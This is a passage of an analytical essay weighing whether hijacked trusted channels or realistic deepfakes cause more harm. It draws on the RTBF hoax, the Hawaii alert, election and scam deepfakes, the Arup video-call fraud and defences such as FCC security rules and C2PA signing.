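When a broadcaster airs a convincing false report, its audience sees the real studio and presenters that a hijacker would want to imitate. In the best-documented example, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster RTBF interrupted a current affairs programme on the evening of 13 December 2006 with a special bulletin. Its usual newsreader, François de Brigode, announced that Flanders was declaring independence. Familiar reporters appeared live from the royal palace and the parliaments, and real politicians gave their reactions. RTBF's journalists had invented the story to revive debate about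 the country's future.

Jäckel and Pauly (2009), in *Die Spaltung Belgiens als Fernsehfiktion*, collected the evidence on how viewers responded. In a text-message poll RTBF ran that evening, 89% of participants said they had believed the story for at least a while, 5% said they had seen through it immediately, and 5% still believed it at the end. The poll was voluntary and open only to people who stayed to watch the debate afterwards. Viewers who felt fooled may have been keener to reply, and anyone who had rushed out to find relatives couldn't take part.

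Other records support the impression that many people took the bulletin seriously, or at least weren't sure:

- The audience grew from 351,000 at the interruption to 670,000 shortly before 9 p.m., presumably in part because viewers told other people to switch on.
- At about 8:45 p.m., landline calls were 46% above those of a comparable Wednesday.
- Between 8 and 9 p.m., visits to RTBF's website tripled, and visits to the site of the newspaper *Le Soir* quadrupled.
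- The call centre that RTBF had set up for the programme received 31,368 calls.

Most of this activity was people checking the story. They called newspapers to ask whether it was true, and many who went online were probably looking for confirmation.

The programme was full of mistakes. Thousands of people seemed to have gathered in Antwerp to celebrate within three minutes of the vote, and police officers wore summer uniforms in one shot and winter ones in another. Experts had told the producer that the scenario was constitutionally impossible. A caption reading "Ceci n'est peut-être pas une fiction" ("This may not be fiction") appeared for three seconds at the start. Few viewers seem to have noticed the mistakes or the caption on a familiar channel with a familiar presenter.

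From about the 33rd minute, a permanent banner stated that the programme was fiction, but ORM's *Bye Bye Belgium*, a newsletter from media researchers in Louvain, says that many viewers went on believing the story. The CSA, the broadcasting regulator, gave RTBF a formal warning in its *Décision du 4 juillet 2007* (2007) and made it read out a statement before the evening news on three occasions.

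RTBF's experiment probably shows close to the most that a hijacker could achieve. The broadcaster controlled every part of the broadcast, prepared for two years and withheld the correction for half an hour. A hijacker would face an owner trying to cut them off and would also have to fake the newsreader, which was very difficult in 2006 and is much easier now.

#### The Georgian invasion that didn't happen

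On 13 March 2010, the pro-government Georgian station Imedi broadcast about half an hour of simulated news in which Russian troops had invaded and President Mikheil Saakashvili was dead. A presenter said at the start that the programme showed a possible future, but no caption repeated this while the report ran, so people who tuned in late had no warning. Some of the footage came from Russia's real invasion in August 2008.

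News reports described overloaded mobile networks, a surge in calls to the emergency services and people running into the streets. Some blamed the programme for heart attacks. There is no audience survey even as good as RTBF's flawed poll, so how many people believed the programme is unknown. The case still suggests that recent experience contributes a lot to belief. Georgians had seen Russian tanks on their roads, and the station needed no visual evidence beyond old footage of those tanks.

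### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. It told people to seek shelter immediately and added, "This is not a drill." A worker at the state's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise. NTI's *When Hawaii Ducked and Covered* says the worker picked the wrong option from a menu, but a federal inquiry later reported that he said he had believed the attack was real. The agency denied the alert on Twitter after 13 minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

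This should be an ideal case for the channel view. The message came from the real alert system and called for immediate action, and the correction was slow. The message was also plausible, because North Korea had tested a long-range missile less than two months earlier and Hawaii had just resumed monthly tests of its nuclear attack siren.

Most residents who responded to a survey by University of Georgia researchers did not seek shelter immediately, although the message told them to, and spent the time looking for more information, according to the university's account, which Progressive Charlestown (2019) reprinted. Harlow's *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert* reports that most of them turned to social media or to family and friends, which disaster researchers call "social milling". The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* concludes that the alert did not cause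 panic.

Interviews and tweets show similar reactions. A University of Delaware researcher began interviewing people in Hawaii two days after the alert and found that confusion had been the most common reaction during it. Only some of the people she interviewed had thought the attack was real. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sorted tweets about the alert by theme. Before the correction, people passed on the warning, asked whether it was real and said how frightened they were. One user had woken up, read the alert and called her parents in tears.

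People can be terrified by a warning and still not take shelter, sometimes because they have no obvious place to go. Many people in Hawaii didn't know where to go, since few houses there have basements and nobody could be sure that a cupboard or a bathtub would help. In Kyiv, a larger share of the hacked Air Alert app's users may have taken shelter, since they knew where to go and had years of practice.

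People who checked other sources also helped spread the correction. BBC Science Focus' *Missile threat?* reports that 16% of the survey's respondents saw and retweeted Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard's message that the alert was a mistake. She posted it about 26 minutes before the official correction reached people's phones. A second trusted source can therefore undo some of the damage before the original channel issues a correction, if people look for one.

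### How stories about panic grow

The most famous case of a false broadcast also shows why evidence of public reactions needs careful treatment. On 30 October 1938, CBS radio in the United States aired Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which told much of the story of a Martian invasion through simulated news bulletins. Newspapers reported the next day that terrified listeners across the country had fled their homes.

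The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic support in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that at least six million people heard the programme, 1.7 million of them thought it was news, and 1.2 million were frightened or disturbed. But his figures for belief and fear relied on a poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast, when newspapers had already widely reported how frightening it had been. He also treated "frightened or disturbed" as equivalent to panic, although a disturbed listener may only have changed the station.

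The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow dispute the legend in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013). A ratings company happened to be telephoning 5,000 households on the evening of the broadcast, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles's programme. None of those listeners described it as a news broadcast. Pooley and Socolow think newspapers exaggerated the panic partly because radio was taking their advertising and the story made broadcasters look irresponsible. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read nearly 2,000 letters about the broadcast for *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015) and found that some listeners had been badly frightened but very few had fled.

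In November 1973, a Swedish radio programme simulated an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear power station, which was still under construction. The press reported widespread panic. When the sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues surveyed people in the area, they found that many listeners had misunderstood the programme and been worried by it, but hardly any had behaved as the press described.

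The reported loss from the Pentagon picture grew in the same way. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* says the picture triggered $500 billion in losses, but a 0.3% fall in the S&P 500 was worth only about $100 billion at the time. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) quotes an early tweet by a market newsletter that described a 30-point fall and a $500 billion "swing". Thirty points were worth about $250 billion, so the newsletter seems to have added the fall and the recovery together, and later writers reported the total as a loss.

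KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the AP hack wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500. That figure fits a fall of about 1%, but the money traders actually lost was almost certainly a small fraction of it. Shareholders who did nothing for five minutes lost nothing. Those who sold near the bottom lost money, and other traders gained what they lost. Baldauf and Mollner found that firms with slower systems were more likely to be caught with outdated prices on offer, while faster firms cancelled theirs in time.

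NTI writes that "panic ensued" after the Hawaii alert, but the survey contradicts this. The reports of heart attacks in Georgia also call for caution, because people have heart attacks every evening and nobody has shown that there were more that night. In the RTBF case, a writer could cite the 31,368 calls to suggest a national trauma, or the 38 complaints to the regulator to suggest that hardly anyone minded. Officials can also have reasons to play down a reaction, as after an enemy's attack, so accounts may understate reactions as well as exaggerate them.

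### What the reactions imply for the three versions

The evidence is strongest for false reports in plain text. A one-sentence report from AP, a short announcement from the SEC and a text alert in Hawaii all had large effects without any forged picture or voice. A video of smoke over the White House could have made the AP report more convincing, but traders reacted before anyone would have had time to watch it.

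The RTBF bulletin is the one good case for the multiplier version. It combined a trusted channel with nearly perfect production and convinced most of the viewers who answered the poll, but nobody knows how many would have believed de Brigode if he had simply read out a statement. The bulletin held viewers' attention for over half an hour, and a bare statement would have been easier to check and dismiss. These advantages are separate from making people believe in the first place, and would matter most for stories that take time to have an effect.

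The results are mixed for the channel-first version. The AP tweet drew a larger reaction than the Pentagon picture, but the tariff rumour drew the largest, and it came from the least trustworthy of the three sources. A defender could reply that traders had come to trust Walter Bloomberg, regardless of its name, because its headlines were usually genuine. That may be true, but if any account with a good record counts as a trusted channel, the channel-first version is much harder to test and less informative about hacked broadcasters.

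Plausibility explains more of the pattern than any of the three versions. The SEC's approval came a day after the false report, and the tariff pause came two days after the rumour. The AP tweet appeared eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing, when another attack seemed more likely than usual. Georgia had recently been invaded, and Hawaii was preparing for North Korean missiles. The zombie alerts and the Kyiv Independent's warhead email came through trusted channels, but their messages were absurd and had little visible effect. Reasons why a successful falsehood was plausible are easy to find afterwards, so this pattern needs testing on cases that someone has rated for plausibility before knowing the outcome.

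Timing also affects the share of people who act before a correction, which is one factor in the harm product. A trader or a program can sell in less than a second, so two minutes were enough for the AP hackers. In Hawaii, most people did not get into shelter during the 38 minutes before the correction, because they spent the time finding out whether they needed to. A forger therefore gains most from a captured channel when the audience can act at once and does not usually check.

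## Deepfakes that spread without a captured channel

Most deepfakes don't involve a hijacked station or a hacked news site. Their makers post them on social media, run them as adverts, or use them in calls to a single victim. Many of these deepfakes seem to achieve very little, as we would expect if the danger of forgery depends mainly on control of a trusted channel. But a few have cost their victims millions of dollars, and sexual deepfakes hurt the people they show even when nobody believes them.

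### Borrowed news brands

A forger who can't break into a broadcaster can still copy its logo. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 906 false reports that Russian influence operations published under the names of 163 real news outlets between March 2023 and September 2026 (*Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*). Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) summarises the findings. The forgers impersonated Euronews most often, with 82 fakes, followed by the French newspaper *Libération*, with 39.

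NewsGuard sells a service that monitors misinformation about brands, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. It announced that fakes had risen by 850%, from 44 in the first half of 2025 to 421 in the first half of 2026. It later added a note that its 2025 searches had been less rigorous, so part of the rise came from more rigorous searching.

The total of 906 could be too low. According to Novaknown, Matryoshka, the most prolific of the three campaigns behind the fakes, posts about a dozen videos a day, which would come to more than 2,000 in six months. But some of those videos don't pose as news. NewsGuard's *Russia's Latest Target* lists the FBI and Microsoft among the other organisations Matryoshka has impersonated.

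A typical fake combines an outlet's graphics with an invented scandal. In July 2026, a forged edition of the Euronews programme *Europe Today* used an AI voice to claim that $11 million had gone to President Zelensky's parents. Some fakes use the names of two outlets. *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026) describes a video with the logo of the Ukrainian news agency Unian that discussed a nonexistent Reuters article about Zelensky plotting to kill a minister he had just fired.

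Other forgers invent an outlet. Euronews (2025) reports that researchers at the security company Recorded Future found at least 200 fictional news sites registered between January and September 2025, 141 of which posed as French. An invented site has no reputation to exploit, but a name that sounds like a news outlet's may be enough, as it apparently was for Channel 24 News in the headline experiments.

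The number of fakes suggests that forgers think a trusted name is worth using. It is weak evidence that they are right, because AI has made logos and voices so easy to copy that a campaign could keep producing fakes even if almost all of them failed.

### The false RTÉ bulletin

A deepfake video during Ireland's 2025 presidential election exploited trust in RTÉ, the national broadcaster. Three days before the vote, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" was showing what looked like an RTÉ bulletin. According to the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*, a deepfake of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and a deepfake of Connolly confirmed it. A fake political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival Heather Humphreys would win automatically.

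The story was more believable because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn a few weeks earlier. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, called the video the first sophisticated deepfake his staff had seen. They reported it to Facebook's owner, Meta, before midnight on the Tuesday, and O'Leary found the account suspended when he got up at 4 a.m. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports instead that Meta removed the page on Wednesday after the Irish Independent contacted the company. The commission had to rely on Meta's cooperation because its formal powers over online interference had not yet come into force, as its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains.

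The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and, according to the Irish Times, drew nearly 30,000 views and 200 shares. The Irish Post reports nearly 200,000 views for the fake account's videos, some of which had been online for days and claimed that voters had spoilt more than half of all ballots. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reports that similar videos were still on YouTube on Wednesday morning. Ireland has about 3.6 million registered voters, so even 200,000 views could have reached at most 6% of them.

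Connolly won in a landslide, but some people may still have believed the video, and the best survey of the election can't settle whether they did. *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (Ireland's Electoral Commission, 2026) describes a panel of 1,312 people, including 387 who did not vote. The non-voters' five most common reasons included being away from home and not knowing whom to choose, but not a belief that the election had been cancelled. The fifth reason, work commitments, came from 9% of non-voters, so a rarer reason would not have made the list. The published summary mentions no question about the deepfake.

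Every news outlet in the country reported Gavin's real withdrawal, but his name was still on the ballot paper and about 100,000 people voted for him. Connolly's fake withdrawal reached far fewer people, and RTÉ itself could deny it, so it would presumably have had less effect on her supporters. The fake might have done more damage on the morning of the vote, with less time for a denial.

### What the view counts are worth

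Few researchers have asked viewers of these fakes what they believed, so most evidence of the fakes' success is view counts. Two recent campaigns that didn't use a news brand allow a rough comparison. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reports that deepfakes of two members of Ukraine's parliament got about 130,000 views on Telegram in two weeks. Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Deepfakes Posing as Polish Soldiers Rack Up 300,000 Views* (2026) describes a campaign that used invented soldiers, with badly translated scripts and inaccurate uniforms that gave its makers away.

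| Forgery | Whose credibility it used | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Fake *Europe Today*, July 2026 | A news programme | Millions |
| AI "Polish soldiers", July 2026 | The Polish army | 300,000 |
| Ukrainian lawmakers, August 2026 | Two politicians | About 130,000 in two weeks |
| Fake RTÉ bulletin, October 2025 | A broadcaster, its journalists and a candidate | Almost 30,000 in 12 hours |

The table does not show that a news brand attracts more viewers. The Euronews fake had the most views and the RTÉ fake had the fewest, although both used a broadcaster's name. Differences in language, platform, time online and the number of accounts each campaign used to push its videos could explain the whole pattern.

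The lawmakers' deepfakes also contained much the same message as the forged Zelensky surrender of 2022, but they spread without hacked websites. Neither had any known effect on the war, as one would expect if Ukrainians rejected the message itself and the channel hardly mattered.

View counts overstate how many people a fake reaches. X, for example, counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, and the same user can be counted twice. Novaknown reports that Storm-1516, another of the Russian campaigns, often gets tens of millions of views for a false story by spreading it through networks of X accounts. Some of those views may come from the campaign's own accounts, and many others may come from people who scrolled past.

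Researchers have doubted the effect of such campaigns for years. In 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a group that investigates disinformation, exposed Doppelganger, a campaign that copied whole news websites. The group's director said public data raised doubts about whether the campaign was succeeding.

The closest measurement of belief comes from an experiment by Vaccari and colleagues, in which a BBC News label made false WhatsApp messages slightly more believable. If fakes in circulation work about as well, a million attentive viewers could still include many thousands who believe the story. The political scientist Alyona Hurkivska, whom Fornusek interviewed, thinks Russian campaigns mostly try to undermine trust in politicians, institutions and the democratic process, rather than to make people believe any one claim.

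Some forgers, such as military units reporting their own progress, are already recognised sources, so they don't need to hack a channel or steal a logo to gain credibility. NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Russian military units have made AI videos of themselves capturing towns they don't control.

### Why there were so few election deepfakes

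The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined, the journalist Adrian Pennington reports. Many people had expected a flood of political deepfakes in the 2024 elections. Because the counts cover only viral cases, they leave out fakes that spread in private groups or reached only a few people.

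Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI changed little, because the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without it. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American charity, in which cheapfakes (fakes made without AI) about the 2024 US election outnumbered AI fakes about seven to one.

Their account explains why deepfakes added little, but not why people who wanted to deceive voters made so few of them once they were almost free to make. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) lists the reasons commentators gave for why deepfakes were scarce earlier: making a good one took time and data, forgers feared leaving traces, and a doctored video was more likely than a plain lie to trigger a platform's filters. By 2024, the time and data were much less of an obstacle.

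In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) argue that the other harms are the important ones. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants, around the two countries' 2024 elections. Deceptive attacks on candidates were much rarer than the fact-checkers had expected. Indian campaigns mostly used AI for flattering or comic pictures that nobody would take for real, and for authorised messages, such as a candidate's speech dubbed into several languages.

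The Indian creators gave practical reasons for avoiding deception. One influencer became more careful about facts after being arrested. The founder of an AI company began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a marketing firm and a popular Instagram page, said he would lose work if people in his small industry caught him doing something shady. Many also saw no need to deceive. A consultant who had made a deliberately cartoonish picture of a candidate said it delivered the message just as well.

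To be believed, a forgery also has to fit what else people know. Eve Chiu, head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party as fake because a real endorsement would have caused an outcry in the world's press. Daepp and colleagues found that forgers therefore tended to reserve deceptive deepfakes for short periods when facts were hard to check, such as border clashes and the media blackouts before a vote.

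Slovakia's 2023 election is a well-known example of that timing. Days before the vote, someone released a fake audio recording in which the journalist Monika Tódová and the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the election. It spread during the official campaign silence, which limited what news outlets could say about it. The party finished second, about five points behind the winner, but nobody has established that the recording changed the result.

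Daepp and colleagues' argument has a gap, which they partly acknowledge. Creators who agree to an interview are likely to be the more scrupulous ones, and the researchers interviewed none in Taiwan. Fear of prosecution or a ruined reputation also does little to restrain anonymous accounts and foreign governments. If these consequences explain why deepfakes are scarce, those that do appear should come mainly from people who don't face them.

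Elections since then fit that prediction fairly well:

- Before Armenia's parliamentary election in 2026, a pro-Kremlin campaign produced 31 fake news reports in one week, according to NewsGuard.
- In March 2026, a fake Euronews clip showed the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar calling Donald Trump a "senile grandpa". Magyar's party won the election the following month.
- Matryoshka targeted Moldova's pro-European government before the September 2025 election, in which the governing party kept its majority.
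- The French agency Viginum has already detected hundreds of operations aimed at the 2027 presidential election. Fornusek (2026), in *Fact check*, mentions a false claim that the politician Raphaël Glucksmann helped set up torture prisons in Ukraine.

The Moldovan and Hungarian results show only that the fakes did not sway enough voters to defeat their targets. The fakes may still have swayed some, and deepfake campaigns that don't involve a hack have so far rarely been tested in a very close race.

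RTÉ reports that two campaign groups, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Hope and Courage Collective, analysed AI-made posts from the Irish campaign and found that only 14% carried a label and the vast majority were of low quality. The false RTÉ bulletin was the exception. Irish Examiner's *Social media firms seldom acted on reports of disinformation* describes about 177 apparent violations of social media companies' own rules, few of which led to any action.

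Election forgeries that spread without a captured channel have mostly failed, which gives some support to the channel view. But the messages sent through hijacked channels in Ukraine and Poland also failed. Unwelcome or implausible political messages seem to do badly however they arrive.

### Presenters who sell fake investments

Scam adverts are better evidence that people believe forgeries, because victims hand over money. *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), reports that forgers targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries with deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. RSF regards these as a small part of the total. Forgers most often used the journalist's face to sell something, such as a dietary supplement or a financial service. A journalist may appear in hundreds of fakes at once and learn about them only from relatives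 or from angry strangers who have lost money.

Television presenters are convenient targets because viewers know and trust them, and many hours of footage show them looking straight at the camera and speaking clearly. Veltman (2026), in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, makes a similar point about American late-night hosts, who are easier to fake than other celebrities.

The advert is only the first stage of the fraud. The European Broadcasting Union's *Spotlight Review #15* describes how journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT traced one network to Serbia, where a former insider explained how its call centre worked. Victims in Europe had lost hundreds of thousands of euros. The Austrian broadcaster ORF found another network that sold bogus medicines, using a different familiar newsreader and "doctor" for each country. Fraudsters also use politicians' faces. The OECD's *AI Deepfake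 Scam Uses Irish Presidential Candidate's Likeness to Promote Fraudulent Investments* (2025) describes how fraudsters cloned a candidate's likeness in the same Irish election to promote fake investments.

Fraudsters don't need to hack a broadcaster to spread these deepfakes because they can buy adverts. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had estimated in internal documents that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. Many of those adverts didn't involve AI, but the figure gives an idea of how widely fraudsters can advertise on a channel open to anyone.

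Official figures don't isolate losses from deepfakes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. About 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of almost $900 million, mostly from investment scams. That figure could overstate deepfake losses, because AI in these complaints can also mean a chatbot or a fake profile picture. It could also understate them, because some victims never learn that a voice was artificial.

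It is also unclear how much realism contributes. Drawing on research on fraudulent emails, Daepp and colleagues suggest that obvious fakery may even help a scammer, because it puts off sceptical people, who would waste the call centre's time, and leaves those who are easier to persuade. On this account, the presenter's face gets the victim to leave a phone number, and a human caller does most of the persuading. Scam adverts are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a forger needs a captured channel, but weaker evidence that the danger comes from realism.

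Daepp and colleagues also explain why scam deepfakes multiplied while political ones stayed rare. A scammer is already breaking the law and has no public reputation to protect, so using AI adds little risk.

### Harm without deception

Sexual deepfakes have long been the most common kind. A 2019 count by the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic (cited in *From deepfake to deep useful*, 2023). More recent figures cover different things. UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

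RSF says that people who make sexual deepfakes of women journalists want to humiliate them and make their work unbearable. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub discovered in 2018 that a pornographic deepfake of her was circulating on WhatsApp. She later wrote that the stress had put her in hospital and that she had become much more cautious about what she posted.

For this kind of harm, the route matters mainly because it determines who receives the picture. A picture sent to a group chat of 25 classmates may hurt a teenager more than one posted on a website with a million strangers, even though nobody trusts the chat as a source of news. Realism probably makes the humiliation worse, but a crude picture can also hurt.

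Deception does play a part in some cases. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photographs from social media into sexual images and threatening to send them to the victim's family or employer. The victim knows the picture is fake and may pay anyway, but the threat works better if the recipients might believe it.

### When a familiar face is the proof of identity

Fraudulent live calls are a harder problem for the channel view because, unlike most sexual deepfakes, they always depend on deception. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then received an invitation to a video conference, where the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present. All of them were fakes.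 The employee made 15 transfers, worth HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems. The fraudsters had apparently prepared the fakes from existing footage, and Hong Kong police said the figures on screen barely interacted with the employee. A fraud on this scale therefore didn't require a deepfake that could hold a conversation.

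The case is unusually close to a comparison between plain text and a realistic forgery, because the same person received the same kind of request in both forms. The employee was suspicious of the email but believed the call. But besides being more realistic, the call put the employee in front of several apparent colleagues, none of whom objected, and questioning the boss in front of them would have been awkward.

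In February 2025, fraudsters cloned the voice of the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and called wealthy business people to ask for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former football club owner, sent nearly €1 million, which police later froze. The request would have seemed more plausible because Iran had released an imprisoned Italian journalist the month before.

A good imitation doesn't always succeed. In September 2024, the American senator Ben Cardin took a video call from a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently been Ukraine's foreign minister. The face and voice matched, but the caller asked such odd political questions that Cardin's staff ended the call. A caller imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive hung up when another Ferrari executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended. In mid-2025, someone used AI to imitate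 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in voice and text messages to three foreign ministers and two American politicians. The State Department said the attempt had failed.

#### Realism as a source of trust

Viewers of a broadcast infer who is responsible for it from the channel, and they judge the recording separately. Someone who gets a call from an unfamiliar number or meeting link knows little about the channel, so they rely on the caller's face and voice to identify them. A realistic forgery can then make the recipient trust the caller, much as a station's name makes viewers trust a hijacked broadcast.

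The odds calculation shows how much easy forgery can weaken the evidence from a video call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee thinks an emailed request has a 5% chance of being genuine, and then sees her boss on a video call. If she thinks a genuine request is 200 times as likely as a fraudulent one to lead to such a call, her confidence rises to about 91%. If she knows that fraudsters can easily fake the call and thinks a genuine request is only twice as likely to lead to one, her confidence rises to less than 10%.

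Extra participants make the mistake worse. An employee who sees five colleagues may treat them as five separate confirmations, even though one forger produced them all.

The Arup case contradicts the multiplier version of the claim as a general rule. Under that version, realism should add most once a forger has captured a trusted channel, but here it apparently made the difference on a channel nobody had vouched for. The case doesn't contradict the plain-text version, which concerns only captured channels. But the employee was suspicious of the email, which shows that plain text from an unverified sender can fail where a deepfaked face succeeds.

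How much a forger gains by capturing a channel depends on how the audience identifies the speaker. People identify the source of a news bulletin or an air-raid alert mostly by the channel it comes through, so a forger gains a great deal by breaking in. On a call, people who know each other rely mostly on face and voice, so a forger gains more from a better imitation. A defender of the channel view could count the boss's face and voice as a trusted channel, but that would make the view nearly empty, since any successful deception involves something the victim trusts.

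The advantage of a good imitation may not last, because it depends on people assuming that a familiar face is hard to fake, and each publicised fraud weakens that assumption. If companies stop accepting a face as proof, fraudsters will need other evidence of identity, such as the executive's real phone number or email account. Many already work this way in business email compromise, where they take over or imitate a company's email accounts to redirect payments. This type of fraud cost American victims about $3 billion in 2025, more than three times the losses in all the complaints that mentioned AI.

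## What defences show

If compromised channels cause most of the harm, securing them and giving people a second channel to check should reduce harm more than detecting fakes does. However, how well these defences have worked is only indirect evidence. Inexpensive channel security may be worth buying even if realistic fakes cause most of the harm, and detectors may fail simply because detection is difficult.

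### Securing the channel

The most direct defence against a hijack is to keep intruders out of the accounts and equipment that publish messages. A second login check helps when someone has stolen a password. In 2019 Google reported that, in research with two American universities, texting a code to the owner's phone blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks, which trick people into revealing their passwords, and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. The research covered ordinary Google accounts, and a newsroom may face more determined attackers. A texted code wouldn't have stopped the hackers who posted from the SEC's account, because they had taken over its phone number and would have received the code themselves.

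Publishers can also require a second employee to approve each message, so that one stolen password isn't enough to publish. Hawaii's emergency agency adopted a two-person rule after its false missile alert. Such a rule might have stopped the false story on the Czech agency's site, which went out through a single account. It would probably not have stopped the hackers in Qatar, who had every employee's password and could have approved their own story. Approval also delays messages, which matters most for alerts that people need within minutes.

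Broadcasters have to protect their equipment as well as their accounts. In late November 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued a notice to broadcasters after intruders hijacked radio stations in Houston and Richmond. *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025) reports that the intruders apparently often got in through poorly secured devices made by Barix. The FCC told stations to install security updates, replace default passwords and put equipment behind firewalls where feasible.

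The FCC had given similar advice in 2020 and 2022, but attacks continued into 2026. In June 2026 it therefore made three precautions compulsory (Federal Register, 2026). Stations must use strong passwords (at least 15 characters) or an equally secure alternative, install security updates promptly, and restrict remote access to their equipment. The rule took effect on 29 September.

The FCC's evidence shows that the weaknesses were basic. In a 2023 national test, about 23% of alert devices were running outdated software or no longer received regular updates. A group representing small stations found 730 servers that exposed the login screen of one brand of alert device to the internet. Ten years before the test, the zombie hoaxers had used default passwords to get in.

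The FCC estimates that the rule will cost at most $26 million a year, or about $1,000 for each of 25,800 stations, cable facilities and satellite providers. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself by preventing a disruption to just 0.00009% of the American economy, but it didn't measure the benefit, so the calculation doesn't show that the rule works. Two months is too short to tell whether hijacks have become rarer.

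The rule doesn't cover emergency alerts sent to mobile phones, because the FCC knew of no successful attack on them. It also doesn't fix a weakness in the older broadcast system that lets some stations pass a false alert on to others. *FCC Adopts New Rules to Modernize Emergency Alert System* (2026) reports that the agency is seeking comments on whether to require authentication of every alert before transmission. Such a requirement might have stopped the Wisconsin station from relaying the zombie hoax.

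Even a well-protected broadcaster depends on companies it doesn't control, such as the streaming firm that hackers used to reach viewers in the Emirates. Its security also can't stop a forger from copying its logo or telephoning a victim.

### Signing pictures and checking the signatures

A provenance record is cryptographically signed data attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Signing a photograph works roughly like this:

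1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as when it took it.
2. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the protected parts of the file change.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera, and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

Anyone with a checking program can then test the record:

1. The program recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded one.
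2. It uses a public key, which the certificate contains, to confirm that the matching private key produced the signature.
3. It checks that the certificate came from an authority on an approved list. C2PA keeps such a list, and only products that pass its conformance programme can get certificates from those authorities.
4. It can also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, but the standard makes this step optional.

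A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since a particular key signed it. It doesn't show that the record is true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. For example, a camera would put a valid signature on a photograph of a staged explosion.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the signer's identity. A signature is therefore a trusted channel, and like a television station, it can carry an outsider's forgery.

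#### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he used the flaw to make the camera sign an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane, without stealing the private key or breaking the cryptography.

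Nikon suspended the service and announced in September that it was revoking every certificate it had issued. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Verification programs also kept accepting the signatures, because by default they didn't check whether certificates had been revoked. When Horshack forced them to check, they correctly rejected his pictures.

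The problem lasted for months. In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues reported in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that one of Adobe's checking tools still showed a signed AI image from a Z6 III as valid. Another tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Nikon couldn't make other companies' software reject its old signatures, whereas a broadcaster can stop a false programme as soon as it regains control of its signal.

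Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature, because the phone leaves that part of the file unprotected. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

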